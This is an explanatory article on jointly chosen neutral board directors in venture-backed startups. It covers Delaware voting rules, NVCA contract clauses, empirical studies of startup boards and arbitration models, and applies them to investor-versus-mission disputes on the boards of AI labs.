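# Jointly chosen independent directors as the deciding vote between investors and mission at AI labs

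## What is a jointly designated independent director?

A jointly designated independent director is a company board member whom two rival groups must both accept and who works for neither. The arrangement comes from American startups funded by venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and usually want board seats in return. The founders choose some directors, the investors choose others, and the two sides agree on one more from outside both groups. This director holds the "neutral seat" and casts the deciding vote, or "swing vote", when the two sides' votes cancel out.

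Some companies that develop advanced AI have directors who represent investors and others whose job is to hold the company to a public mission. If the two groups hold equal numbers of seats, someone has to break ties, and a jointly designated independent director, an outsider whom both sides trust, is an obvious candidate. How well that would work depends a good deal on the mechanics of boards, which are simple but easy to get wrong.

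### What a board decides, and what a tie does

A company's board of directors oversees the managers who run it from day to day. The board hires and fires the top executives, approves large budget items and starts transactions that permanently change the company, such as issuing shares, going public or selling it (Ewens and Malenko, *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, 2025). Investors often hold contractual vetoes as well, but a veto only lets them block a sale, not start one, so even investors with excellent contracts bargain hard over board seats.

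The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets the voting rules for companies governed by Delaware law, including Anthropic and many other American companies. Unless a company's founding documents set a different rule, more than half of all directors must attend for a meeting to count, and a motion passes if more than half of the directors present vote for it. A two-two vote therefore fails, and nothing changes.

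A tied board vote favors the side that wants to keep things as they are, because the side that wants change needs one more vote. If directors split two to two on whether to dismiss the chief executive or sell the company, the chief executive keeps the job and the company isn't sold.

The count runs against directors *present*, which has a consequence for anyone in a neutral seat. With five directors in the room, a motion needs three votes. If the blocs split two-two and the fifth director abstains out of delicacy, the motion fails exactly as if that director had voted no. Staying away can be worse. Suppose the fifth director misses the meeting and so does one of the founders: the three who remain are enough for a valid meeting, and the two investors carry whatever they like. (The board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing, so a lone objector can always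 force a proper vote.)

Delaware lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others, so a chair or chief executive may hold a casting vote, an extra vote that breaks ties. A company with such a provision does not need a neutral director, and a tie amounts to a loss for the side without the casting vote. Most boards instead have an odd number of seats to avoid deadlock, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Glossary* notes.

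If a board deadlocks, a shareholder may, as a last resort, ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint a custodian. This power comes from the part of the statute that begins with the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*. The court may use it when directors are so divided that they cannot act, the business faces irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end the division themselves. These conditions are hard to meet, and the judge chooses the custodian, so two sides that expect to quarrel would normally prefer to choose an outsider themselves in advance.

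### Four powers over one seat

Control of a board seat consists of at least four powers, which different parties can hold.

Designating a director means naming the person who will fill a seat. The right to do so usually comes from a contract and doesn't by itself put anyone on the board. Electing a director means casting the shareholder votes that put that person on the board. By default in Delaware, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, though a charter can reserve particular seats for the holders of a particular class of shares. A voting agreement links designation to election. It is a contract in which shareholders promise to use their votes in a stated way. If all shareholders have promised to vote for whomever the investors name, the investors' designation has the same practical effect as an election.

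Removing a director means ending the person's service early. By default, the holders of a majority of the shares can do this at any time, with or without a reason. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without a reason.

People often overlook the power to renew a director's term. Delaware companies elect directors every year unless they have staggered terms, so each year somebody decides, actively or by default, whether a director continues. A director whose term has expired stays on the board until a successor takes over or the director resigns or is removed. Declining to renew a director is therefore similar to removal but requires no accusation or explanation. If the parties cannot agree on a successor, however, the old director stays in place.

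A shareholder could have the right to designate a director but no power to remove them, or the power to remove a director but no right to designate one. The second case matters more for neutrality.

### Independent and neutral

"Independent" describes a director's ties to the company and its investors. In their study of startup boards, Ewens and Malenko count a director as independent if the person is not an employee or founder of the company and is not an employee, shareholder or partner of any of its investors.

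A director is "neutral" here if two rival parties both had to accept the director and neither can remove them alone. Malenko's plain-language summary of the same research combines neutrality with independence, describing independent directors as unaffiliated people "mutually elected by the two parties". The two qualities often occur together in startups, but a retired executive with no ties to anyone, whom the investors alone chose and can dismiss, is independent and not neutral.

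Law Insider's *Common use of Board Composition Clause in Contracts* includes a clause that gives a company an "Independent Director" initially chosen by the board. Lenders who hold most of the company's notes may then ask for the director's removal "for any reason, or no reason". This director has the same title as someone in a neutral seat on a startup's board, but is unlikely to have the same incentives.

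Company law does not ensure that a director is neutral between investors and mission. Delaware law treats a director as "disinterested" in a particular deal if the director is not a party to it, has no material stake in it, and has no material relationship with someone who does. Under the Delaware Code, being nominated or elected by an interested party is not, of itself, evidence against a director. A court could therefore treat an outsider chosen by an investor as disinterested in a sale that the investor badly wants. This test may be sensible for a judge reviewing one transaction, but it gives little assurance to two sides choosing someone to break every future tie.

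Even a person who passes both tests has leanings. Ewens and Malenko find that independent directors who join early often have experience as founders, which may incline them to side with the entrepreneur. The mutual-acceptance test lets each side see such sympathies beforehand and refuse the candidate, but it does not remove them.

### A five-seat board

In the textbook case, the board has five seats: two for founders or other executives, two for investors and one for an outsider both sides agree on. The median startup board has this structure after the second round of financing, according to Ewens and Malenko, though many startups never have such a board.

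Suppose one founder is the chief executive, sales have disappointed, and the investors move to bring in a professional manager. Both founders vote no, leaving the board tied two-two, so the independent director decides whether the founder keeps the job. The independent director would also cast the deciding vote if a larger company offered to buy the startup and the investors wanted to sell while the founders wanted to keep building.

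In most meetings the founders and investors agree, and their four votes pass the motion whatever the independent director thinks. The independent director also can't pass a motion alone, because every motion needs two more votes. The director therefore has a great deal of power, but only over the narrow set of questions where the two sides disagree.

All of this assumes that each pair votes together. Broughman (2008), in *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance*, makes this assumption in a formal model of the tie-breaking seat, where every director except the outsider acts for the side that appointed them. He acknowledges that directors legally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but argues that this duty restrains startup directors very little in practice. He also notes that early and late investors can want different things. When a bloc splits, someone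 other than the outsider may have the deciding vote.

### The standard clause

Most startups base their board arrangements on existing models. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American venture industry's trade body, publishes free model contracts, which Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes as the industry benchmark. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* lists the voting agreement among the most recently revised contracts. The changes Foley & Lardner highlights concern staged investments, national-security promises and company policies, not the shared seat. The wording discussed below comes from NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2020).

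The parties are the company, the investors and the "Key Holders", meaning the founders and usually anyone else with a large block of ordinary shares. Each shareholder promises to vote all their shares to fill the board in a set way. A named lead investor and a second investor each designate one director for as long as they keep a minimum number of shares. The founders designate another, the chief executive gets a seat by virtue of the job, and the fifth seat goes to the "Mutual Director".

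That person must meet two conditions. The first is independence, which means not being an "Affiliate" of the company or of any investor. The definition covers officers, directors and partners, along with anyone who controls the organisation or is under common control with it. It does not obviously cover an ordinary employee, a former colleague or a friend. The companion model term sheet from the NVCA (2020), a short document recording the parties' initial agreement, instead specifies someone "not employed by the Company", and a careful drafter would include both requirements.

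The second condition is acceptance, which the drafters offer in two alternative versions. In one, the person must be acceptable to the holders of a majority of the founders' shares and to the holders of a majority of the investors' shares. This version counts only founders who still work for the company, so a founder whom the board has dismissed has no say in choosing the next neutral director. In the other version, the person must be acceptable to the rest of the board, including whoever is chief executive at the time.

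Small changes in wording can change who controls a board seat. *Salamone*, a dispute over the board of Westech Capital, reached the Delaware Supreme Court after the parties had altered the NVCA form. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement* recounts that, for one seat, they changed "the holders of a majority of the Shares" to "the majority of the holders". The first phrase counts shares, while the second can be read as counting people. In a company with one big investor and a dozen small ones, the first may let the big investor choose the director alone, and the second may let the small investors outvote them. The parties had also reworded the clause on independent directors.

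If the two sides cannot agree on a new Mutual Director, the sitting one is re-elected if willing, unless the parties have already removed that person. Otherwise the seat stays empty, leaving the five-seat board with two directors from each side, which favors whichever side prefers the status quo.

The model form protects the Mutual Director's neutrality most through its removal rules. It overrides Delaware's default, under which a majority of shares could dismiss the director at will. Instead, those entitled to choose a director must approve the removal, though the parties may add an exception for serious misconduct. Under the clause, a director is also removed at the request of "any party" entitled to designate that director, which could be misread as letting either side remove the Mutual Director alone. The drafters explain in a footnote that removing a director chosen by several parties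 requires the consent of each. Anyone adapting the form for a company where the stakes are high should probably put that rule in the clause itself.

Amending the agreement normally requires the consent of the company, the founders and the investors. Each named investor can also veto changes to its own seat, and the founders can veto changes to theirs, but no such veto protects the Mutual Director's seat. The company's bylaws usually fix the size of the board and often let the directors change it. Two investor directors and a sympathetic outsider could in principle vote to add seats, after which the outsider's vote would no longer be needed. The NVCA's drafters warn lawyers to check the charter for limits on this.

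When a chief executive loses the job, the shareholders must also remove that person from the board and elect the successor. So in the dismissal vote described earlier, if the outsider votes yes, the founder stops being chief executive and one of the two founder votes on the board passes to a newcomer whom the investors wanted. That can end the balance that gave the outsider the deciding vote.

Finally, the agreement expires when the company first sells shares to the public, when the company is sold, or when the parties agree to end it. After a public offering, shareholders can vote as they please, and the seat that the two sides used to fill jointly goes to whoever wins the most votes.

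### Moving the seat to an AI lab

The proposal to give AI labs a neutral board seat of this kind is borrowed from startups. The two closest AI cases, the board that Google and its London lab DeepMind negotiated and the board that OpenAI agreed to in November 2023, only approximate it. How the seat would have to change for a lab depends on who sits on the lab's board.

The investor bloc consists of directors chosen by people who hold shares for profit. The mission bloc consists of directors appointed by a mission body, such as a trust, foundation or nonprofit, to hold the company to its stated public purpose. Such labs are often public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Perkins Coie describes this as a commitment to spend some profits or resources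 on the public benefit, but the form also changes what directors may weigh in every vote. It doesn't determine who the directors are, so if investors elect the whole board, their nominees will do the balancing.

A mission body fills that gap. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's version, describes a trust whose trustees hold a special class of shares that have almost no financial value but carry the right to elect directors. In the original design, the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. With three of five, the mission side has a majority, so there are no ties for an outsider to break. A neutral seat is for cases where neither the investors nor the mission body will concede a majority to the other.

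In a startup, the founders are one of the two rival sides, but at an AI lab the rivalry is between profit and mission, and founder-managers have ties to both. They own shares, often a lot of them, and need investors' money, but many also started the lab because of the mission. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders see safety and commercial success as going hand in hand, and someone with that belief may not recognise a conflict when the other directors do. Founder-managers might well vote with investors on a new funding round and with the mission bloc on delaying a product, so whether the jointly chosen director casts the deciding vote depends on which side they take.

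The table assumes the ordinary majority rule, every director present, and investor and mission directors on opposite sides of a motion.

| Seats | Votes needed | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 investor, 2 mission, 1 neutral | 3 of 5 | The neutral director |
| 2 investor, 2 mission, 1 chief executive | 3 of 5 | The chief executive |
| 2 investor, 2 mission, 1 chief executive, 1 neutral | 4 of 6 | The chief executive and the neutral director if they agree; otherwise the motion fails |
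| 2 investor, 2 mission, 1 chief executive, 2 neutral | 4 of 7 | The neutral directors if they agree; otherwise the chief executive |
| 2 investor, 2 mission, 2 founder-managers, 1 neutral | 4 of 7 | The founder-managers if they vote together; otherwise the neutral director |

In the last line, the neutral director never decides a yes-or-no question as long as each of the three two-member groups votes together. At least two of the groups must agree, which gives them four of the seven votes. When investors and mission directors disagree, management decides.

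A lab would also have to change the drafting of the NVCA clause, which requires both founders and investors to accept the Mutual Director, by replacing the founders with the mission body. It would have to decide whether managers should have a veto too, because the version that requires approval from all the other directors would give one to any manager on the board. A voting agreement binds shareholders, so a charity or trust without shares has no votes to pledge and cannot elect a director. Anthropic's lawyers solved that problem by creating a class of shares for the trustees and writing its powers into the charter. A lab that wanted its neutral seat to outlast a public offering would need to do something similar, because the startup contract would lapse when the company went public.

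## How common are tie-breaking directors in startups, and when do they appear?

Neutral seats are fairly common in American startups, though less common than early research suggested, and few keep their deciding power for long. No law requires a private company to put an outsider on its board, so founders and investors have to want one. Malenko points to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions of dollars while its founder and chief executive was the only director.

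### How many boards neither side controls

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) uses contracts that 14 venture capital firms provided for 213 investments in 119 companies, from December 1986 to April 1999. The contracts show who had the right to fill each board seat. Some seats belonged to investors, some to founders, and the rest were "outsider" seats that the two sides filled by mutual agreement, which makes them effectively neutral seats.

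Kaplan and Stromberg had board terms for 201 financing rounds. Investors held a majority of the board seats in 25% of those rounds, founders in 14%, and neither side in 61%. The 14 venture firms they studied were not a random sample. Kaplan and Stromberg already had relationships with these firms and suspect that they were better than average.

Ewens and Malenko (*Journal of Finance*, 2026) assembled a much larger sample of 7,780 startups that raised venture money between 2002 and 2017. Their main source was Form D, a notice that companies file with the US securities regulator when they raise money privately, which lists the directors and marks which of them are also executives. They merged these filings with VentureSource, a commercial database, and classified the remaining directors by hand from online profiles. In almost half of the company-years, using VentureSource alone would have led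 to a different conclusion about who controlled the board.

In this sample, neither side controls the board in about a third of cases. One likely cause of the gap between a third and 61% is the counting rule. Kaplan and Stromberg counted a side as in control only if it had a majority of seats. Ewens and Malenko also count a side that has exactly half the seats if the other side has fewer. On a six-seat board with three investors, two founders and one outsider, Kaplan and Stromberg would say that nobody has control, while Ewens and Malenko would say the investors do. The outsider on such a board can join the founders to block the investors, but can't give the founders a majority. Since the median board in Kaplan and Stromberg's study had six seats, the rule probably matters a good deal.

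The two teams also counted different things, since Kaplan and Stromberg included seats that a contract reserved but nobody had filled, whereas Ewens and Malenko counted people. Kaplan and Stromberg's sample comes mostly from the late 1990s and from a handful of established investors. *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman, 2013) assumes that most startups share control through a mutually appointed director and models how such a board bargains. In Ewens and Malenko's larger, more recent sample, most startups do not share control this way.

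After the first round of venture financing, only 18% of startup boards have an independent director who can break a tie between founders and investors. Ewens and Malenko classify 32% of boards at this stage as "shared", meaning that neither side controls them. The other 14% can deadlock because they are split evenly between founders and investors with no outsider, such as a board with one founder and one investor. About 37% of first-round boards have an independent director of some kind, so roughly half of those directors sit on boards that one side already controls.

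Neither team could check both a director's independence and neutrality. Ewens and Malenko know whether a director worked for or invested alongside one of the parties, but for most companies they don't know whether both sides had to approve the director. Kaplan and Stromberg know that both sides had to approve the director but did not study who was chosen.

Form D also leaves out some startups. Companies that raise money within a single state can avoid filing, which probably explains why California startups make up 39% of the sample but 50% of comparable companies outside it. Ewens and Malenko compared filers and non-filers in Massachusetts, where records are better, and found that filers had larger boards but a similar mix of directors.

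### When the outsider arrives

The table gives Ewens and Malenko's average board after each round of venture financing.

| Financing round | Startups | Board size | Investor directors | Executives | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,780 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4,915 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Third | 2,794 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 1,478 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

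The number of executives on the board hardly changes between the first round and the fourth, while investors gain almost two seats. Each row covers fewer startups than the last because many fail, sell themselves or stop raising money, but Ewens and Malenko found the same pattern when they looked only at startups that had survived a given number of years.

The typical first-round board has two founders or other executives and one investor, so the founders control it. The second round usually adds another investor, which alone would create a two-two tie. Ewens and Malenko write that an independent director tends to join at the same time, "as if to prevent a deadlock situation" or an outright switch to investor control. The timing makes sense because the parties nearly always negotiate the right to fill board seats when the company issues new shares.

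The textbook five-seat board, split two, two and one, combines the median number of each kind of seat after the second round, taken separately. Only 36% of boards are shared at this stage, and that figure again includes some even splits without an outsider. One side therefore controls the board at nearly two-thirds of startups, even though this is when neutral seats are most typical.

### Is the seat likelier where conflict is likelier?

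If founders and investors create neutral board seats to settle disputes, those seats should be more common where disputes are more likely. One obvious dispute is whether to replace the founder as chief executive, and some investors replace chief executives much more often than others. For each investor, Ewens and Malenko divided the number of chief executives replaced at its companies by the number of companies in its portfolio, and updated the figure every quarter. They labeled the top 25% of investors "top CEO replacers" and then looked at startups' first-round boards.

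Startups with at least one such investor were 7.5 percentage points more likely to have an independent director, against an average of 37%. They were 3.5 points more likely to have one who could break ties, against an average of 18%. The differences shrank only slightly, to 7.0 and 2.9 points, after Ewens and Malenko controlled for investor experience.

More than half of the additional independent directors therefore sat on boards where their vote did not break ties. Those companies might have wanted an outsider for advice, since fear of conflict doesn't obviously explain their choice.

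A companion test supports the tie-breaker idea more clearly. When an investor had previously funded a company run or founded by the same person, the board was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a tie-breaking independent director, but no less likely to have an independent director of some kind. People who choose to work together again presumably trust each other more, which seems to be why they more often go without a tie-breaking vote.

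Investors were not randomly assigned to startups, so this correlation may not be causal. Investors who often replace chief executives may choose companies with untested founders, who would benefit from an experienced outsider whatever disputes the board expected. Founders also control the typical first-round board, so an investor who foresees wanting a new chief executive may push for an outsider to weaken the founders' control. Ewens and Malenko think the seat protects each side from the other, but the same correlation would appear if it mainly protected the investor. They control for the year, the industry, the state and the investors' experience, which rules out some other explanations but not these two.

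The effects are also modest. Most startups with a top CEO replacer among their first investors still had no tie-breaking outsider, and many startups without such an investor had one.

### How the two sides choose, and whom they get

In *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms*, Broughman (2010) used data from Silicon Valley startups to study how founders and investors try to find an unbiased director. His descriptive figures cover 54 companies, according to Ewens and Malenko, so they are better evidence of which methods exist than of how common each one is. In his 2008 draft, Broughman describes two methods that companies write into their charters and voting agreements. Typically, the founders and the venture investors must approve the director unanimously. Other companies require separate majorities of the ordinary shareholders and of the investors, much as one version of the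 NVCA clause does.

When the choice must be unanimous, any one early investor or cofounder can block a candidate everyone else likes. This makes a partisan director less likely, but it also raises the chance that the seat stays empty. Broughman compares the process to choosing an arbitrator and argues that it helps keep either side from capturing the director. A unanimity requirement is reasonable evidence that the parties expected disputes and wanted someone acceptable to both, but it isn't evidence of how the directors they chose behaved afterwards.

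Ewens and Malenko collected details on about 8,000 independent directors. A quarter of those with known careers had founded a company. Fewer than one in ten had sat on the board of a public company. The average stay on a startup's board was a little over three years, and the median was two.

Ewens and Malenko looked for past investments, board service or employment in the venture industry that linked independent directors to someone else on the board. About 20% of independent directors had such a link in the first financing round, and 30% did by the fourth. Almost all of these links were to investors, and only about 1% of independent directors had a known link to the founders.

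Some of that imbalance may come from the method, since venture industry records are more likely to reveal an investor's ties than a founder's. To check, Ewens and Malenko searched online for educational, work and social ties in a small random sample, and found no important ones they had missed. When they reclassified connected directors as representatives of the side they had ties to, 10% to 13% of the shared boards became investor-controlled and 1% to 3% became founder-controlled. So at least one in ten boards that look balanced on paper probably isn't, and most of the unbalanced ones favor investors.

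The average independent director held 1.16 board seats in the sample over a whole career, and at least three-quarters held just one. This is reassuring because a director who doesn't expect another startup seat has less reason to please the investors who might offer one. But the count misses seats at companies outside the sample, and investors can do directors other favors.

The kind of person who gets the seat also changes as a startup ages. Ewens and Malenko compared directors who joined at least five years after the first venture round, 12% of the total, with those who joined earlier. Former founders were about half as likely as others to join that late, while people who had served on public company boards were nearly twice as likely. Directors without prior ties were no more common in young companies than in old ones, but they were more likely to have joined before investors took control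 of the board.

Ewens and Malenko conclude that independent directors begin mainly as mediators and become mainly advisers. An outsider without ties can help settle arguments between evenly matched sides. Once the investors can outvote everyone, there are fewer arguments to settle, and knowing how to run a large company becomes more valuable. Another sign of this shift is that startups with inexperienced investors add more new independent directors in later rounds than startups with experienced ones, although the two groups look alike in the first round.

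Stock exchange rules require public companies in the United States to have a majority of independent directors, which partly explains why startups add them late. Near their exit, 35% of startups heading for a public offering add an independent director, compared with 15% of startups about to be bought. These late directors have the same title as the early tie-breakers, but they often joined to satisfy a listing requirement.

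### Nobody has counted the votes

All of this evidence concerns who sat on boards and who had the right to appoint them. None of the datasets records how neutral directors voted or how often their votes were needed to break a tie. Ewens and Malenko infer the directors' role as mediators from their résumés and when they joined the board.

The best description of the job in their paper comes from Reid Hoffman, who cofounded LinkedIn and later became a venture capitalist. He recalls helping a divided board reach a compromise on share grants while he was an independent director. If other neutral directors work the same way, much of their influence comes before a vote, and even complete board minutes might miss it. Hoffman is describing his own performance, which is a reason for some caution.

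Researchers disagree about what the seat does. Kaplan and Stromberg think it plausible that outside directors side with the investors as the founder's performance worsens, so that a neutral seat passes control to investors when a company is in trouble. Broughman objects that an outsider may favor a compromise that neither side would have chosen if it had control, but he acknowledges that the existing data fit both accounts. If neutral directors do tend to join the investors when money is short, the mission bloc at an AI lab would lose its disputes at roughly the times when investors had the strongest reasons to set the mission aside.

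It is also unknown whether disputes go better with a neutral director. The nearest evidence is a study of startup sales by Broughman and Jesse Fried, cited by Ewens and Malenko. It found that when investors did not control the board, ordinary shareholders were more likely to receive some money before investors had collected everything their contracts promised. Investors without a majority had to win over other directors, sometimes by giving up part of their own payout. But boards that investors don't control include those that founders do, so the result can't be attributed to neutral directors.

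These studies don't address public missions. The founders and investors on a startup's board all own shares, so nearly all of them gain if the company does well, even when they disagree about when to sell it or who should run it. A mission body may have no financial stake and may want the company to turn down a profitable product. Ewens and Malenko suggest that mediation could matter in other companies with large shareholders whose interests conflict, but leave the question to future research.

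### Shared control usually gives way to investor control

Shared control tends to be a transitional stage for startups. Ewens and Malenko tracked who controlled each board from one financing year to the next. When founder-controlled boards changed hands, 71% became shared, and when shared boards changed hands, 85% went to investors. Investors usually kept control once they had it, with 89% of investor-controlled boards unchanged at the next observation. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

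About 64% of shared boards were still shared one financing year later. If that rate stayed constant, roughly four in ten would still be shared after two financing years and one in four after three. That is long enough to settle some important arguments, but short for an arrangement meant to guard a mission for decades.

Investors can usually gain control of a shared board without the neutral director leaving. The average number of independent directors keeps rising in later rounds, but the number of investor directors rises faster. Suppose a startup's board has two founders, two investors and one neutral director, and a new investor receives two seats. The investors now have four of the seven votes, so the neutral director's vote no longer decides any question on which the investors agree. Investors took control of 46% of shared boards in financing years when the size of the board changed,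 compared with 31% across all financing years.

Some contracts give the investors control without any new financing. In 18% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, the agreement changed the board in the investors' favor if the company did badly. The trigger was almost always a missed dividend or a missed payment for buying back the investors' shares. Investors could demand a buyback in 79% of rounds, typically after five years. If the company couldn't pay, about a third of those contracts gave the investors control of the board, the right to sell the company, or both. When Kaplan and Stromberg treat these clauses as triggered, the share of boards that neither side controls falls from 61% to 52%.

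The founders' shrinking ownership explains only part of the shift toward investor control. Ewens and Malenko estimated founders' stakes at companies that disclosed their valuations. Among companies where those stakes were similar, investor control still became more likely with each round. Bargaining power also matters. As venture capital became easier to find, the share of startups whose investors controlled the board after the second round fell from 60% among those that first raised venture money in 2003 to about 25% among those that first did so in 2013. Founder control almost doubled, while shared control stayed about as common or rose slightly.

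Ewens and Malenko's strongest causal evidence comes from a drop in computing costs. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, many internet startups no longer had to buy their own servers and needed less money from investors. In the industries that benefited most, founder control after the first main venture round rose by about 7 percentage points relative to other industries, and investor control fell by about 7. Shared control, in which neutral directors hold the deciding vote, therefore barely changed.

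Labs that train the largest AI models are in the opposite position, because they need enormous sums for computing hardware and must keep raising money. If the relationship holds in that direction, their boards will face more pressure to move toward investor control than the boards of ordinary startups. New investors could ask for seats at each financing, and one or two added seats would be enough to leave a neutral director without the deciding vote.

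## Why would rival blocs give a third person the deciding vote?

Each bloc on a divided board would rather have its own majority. When they agree to a neutral seat, both give up that hope for a while and let someone with much less at stake settle their worst disagreements. The usual explanation is that each side fears a rival majority more than it fears the outsider.

### Holdup

Suppose investors hold three of the five board seats at an AI lab that has just finished training a new system. The mission body wants six months of safety tests. The investors privately think three months would be about right, since a scandal would hurt them too. But because they control the board, they can threaten to release the system next week unless the mission body gives up something else they want, such as its veto over a sale of the company. The threat can work even if the investors don't want an early release,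 as long as the mission body believes they might go through with it.

In what economists call holdup, one side uses its control over a decision to extract a concession, by threatening to decide in a way that is bad for the company as a whole. A mission bloc with a majority could do this, for example by blocking every release until the investors paid for a research program that had little to do with safety. No contract can cover every decision a company will face, so whoever controls the board when an unforeseen question comes up has some room for holdup.

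Bargaining can limit the damage, but Broughman, building on work by the economists Aghion and Bolton, shows that it works better when the founder controls the board than when the investors do. If a founder in control prefers a wasteful course, the investors can pay the founder to choose a better one. The company then makes the best decision overall, but investors who foresee such payments may refuse to invest. If the investors control the board, the founder has to pay them, and founders rarely have much besides their shares. The investors may then get their way even when the founder loses more than they gain.

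A mission body with little money is in the same position as the founder. It may care a great deal about a six-month delay but have nothing to offer investors in exchange. A nonprofit that owns a large stake in the lab could offer some of its shares, but it would then have fewer to offer in the next dispute.

Broughman argues that contracts that give investors control when a company misses a target don't solve the problem either, because they only determine which side gets its preferred option.

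### Two proposals and one deciding vote

The board in Broughman's model of the neutral seat has three directors: a founder, an investor and an outsider. Events happen in this order:

1. The founder and the investor sign a contract that divides future profits and board seats, and the investor pays in the money.
2. A situation arises that the contract did not cover, such as an offer to buy the company.
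3. The founder and the investor each propose one course of action.
4. If the proposals match, the company follows them. If they differ, the outsider must pick one of the two, without changing it.
5. The company earns what it earns, and the parties divide the profits as agreed.

The founder and the investor can also make a deal without the outsider, because their two votes are a majority. The outsider still affects that deal, because both know what will happen if they don't reach one.

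The outsider gives some weight to the founder's interests and the rest to the investor's. An impartial outsider weighs them equally and therefore prefers the action with the largest combined benefit. Suppose the possible actions run from 0, the founder's favorite, to 100, the investor's favorite, and both know that the outsider prefers 50. If the investor proposes 70, the founder can win with 31, which is slightly closer to 50. If the investor proposes 65 instead, the founder can win with 36. Either side can lose to a slightly more moderate proposal until both propose 50. Neither can then gain by changing its proposal, a situation economists call an equilibrium, and the outsider has nothing left to decide because the two proposals are identical.

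Broughman also gives a numerical example in which the investor gets all the profits and the founder gets benefits that no contract can transfer, such as the pleasure of running the company. Each side receives 1 from its own favorite action, 0 from the rival's favorite and 0.75 from the midpoint. The table shows the outcome of each arrangement under these payoffs, using Broughman's assumption that the founder is the stronger bargainer.

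| Who decides | Action taken | Investor ends with | Founder ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder | 50, after the investor pays 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 |
| The investor | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| An outsider whom both know to prefer 50 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| An outsider whose view could be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 50, after the investor pays about 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With the unpredictable outsider deciding, the two sides would propose 25 and 75, and each would win half the time. Both would rather settle on 50 than take that gamble, but the founder can get a small concession from the investor in return for agreeing.

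The investor's column shows why predictability matters. If the project costs 0.70, an investor will fund it with the predictable outsider on the board, because the expected return is 0.75. With the unpredictable outsider, the investor expects only 0.69 and refuses. Rival blocs considering a neutral seat therefore have a reason to prefer someone with a long public record over someone with no known opinions, even if the second person looks more neutral.

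An outsider biased toward the founder does less harm than one biased toward the investor, because the investor can pay to move the company back to the best action, while the founder may not be able to afford to. At a lab whose mission body has little money, bargaining would fail to correct an outsider's bias toward investors.

Several of Broughman's assumptions are doubtful for an AI lab. His assumption that nobody bribes the outsider is reasonable, because the law forbids paying for a director's vote. But he also assumes that the outsider wants to be invited onto other boards and so protects a reputation with both founders and investors. He cites evidence that disputing parties tend to veto arbitrators who consistently favor one side. There are far fewer leading AI labs than startups, though, so a neutral director at a lab probably can't expect a second such seat. The director's leaning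 would therefore depend more on who nominates and reappoints them.

In his model, payoffs also change smoothly along a single scale, and each further step away from a side's preferred outcome lowers its payoff by more than the last. That is plausible for the price of a company, but less so for the safety of an AI system.

### A release dispute on a scale of 0 to 100

Broughman's rule of choosing between two proposals comes from final-offer arbitration, which is used to settle disputes such as those over police and professional baseball salaries. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them. The rule is meant to discourage exaggeration, because an extreme offer is likely to lose.

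Take a lab where 0 means delaying a new AI system indefinitely and 100 means releasing it now. The investor bloc wants 90 and the mission bloc wants 10. Neither knows exactly where the neutral director stands, but both believe that her preferred point is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and that she will choose whichever proposal is closer to it. Suppose that the mission bloc proposes 40. The investors' options look like this:

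| Investors propose | Chance that the director picks it | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 47.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 50 |
| 70 | 25% | 47.5 |
| 90 | 0% | 40 |

The investors do best by proposing 60, because they would lose to the mission bloc if they proposed what they really want. By the same arithmetic, the mission bloc's best response to 60 is 40, so the proposals settle at 40 and 60.

*A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong 2004) gives the general rule for two sides who care only about the average result. Each side's proposal sits 1 ÷ (2 × density) from the median of the arbitrator's likely views, the point with equal chances on either side. Density measures how tightly those views bunch around the median. Here the probability is spread evenly over 20 points, so the density is 1/20 and the distance is 10.

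The proposals move toward the middle but don't meet, which disappointed some early supporters of the method. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that for most common patterns of uncertainty, the offers are at least two standard deviations apart. The gap is smaller when the blocs are less uncertain about the director's view. If the blocs in the example thought her view could be anywhere from 10 to 90, they would propose exactly 10 and 90, and the neutral seat would produce no moderation.

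The two proposals move closer together if each bloc minds a large defeat much more than a small one, as the founder and investor do in Broughman's example. In the release dispute, they move to 42 and 58. Optimism has the opposite effect. According to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015), earlier research showed that parties make more extreme offers when each expects the arbitrator to lean their way. Such optimism seems likely on a lab's board, where safety-minded directors may think the evidence of danger is clear and investors may find it flimsy.

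Suppose instead that the director's view lies between 60 and 80. Both proposals shift up by 20, to 60 and 80, and the average result rises from 50 to 70. The mission bloc now proposes what the investors proposed before. An observer could not detect the shift from the director's voting record, because the two sides are still 20 points apart and she still sides with each about half the time. The mission body would not gain by appointing tougher directors to its bloc, since a bloc that wanted 0 instead of 10 would still do best by proposing 60.

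Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. Armstrong reports that parties have historically settled more disputes on their own when they faced final-offer arbitration than when the arbitrator could write the settlement. Trainor's student paper, *Final-Offer Arbitration*, gives the example of Canada, which lost three corporate tax disputes with the United States between 2010 and 2012. Tax experts in both countries blamed Canada for asking for too much.

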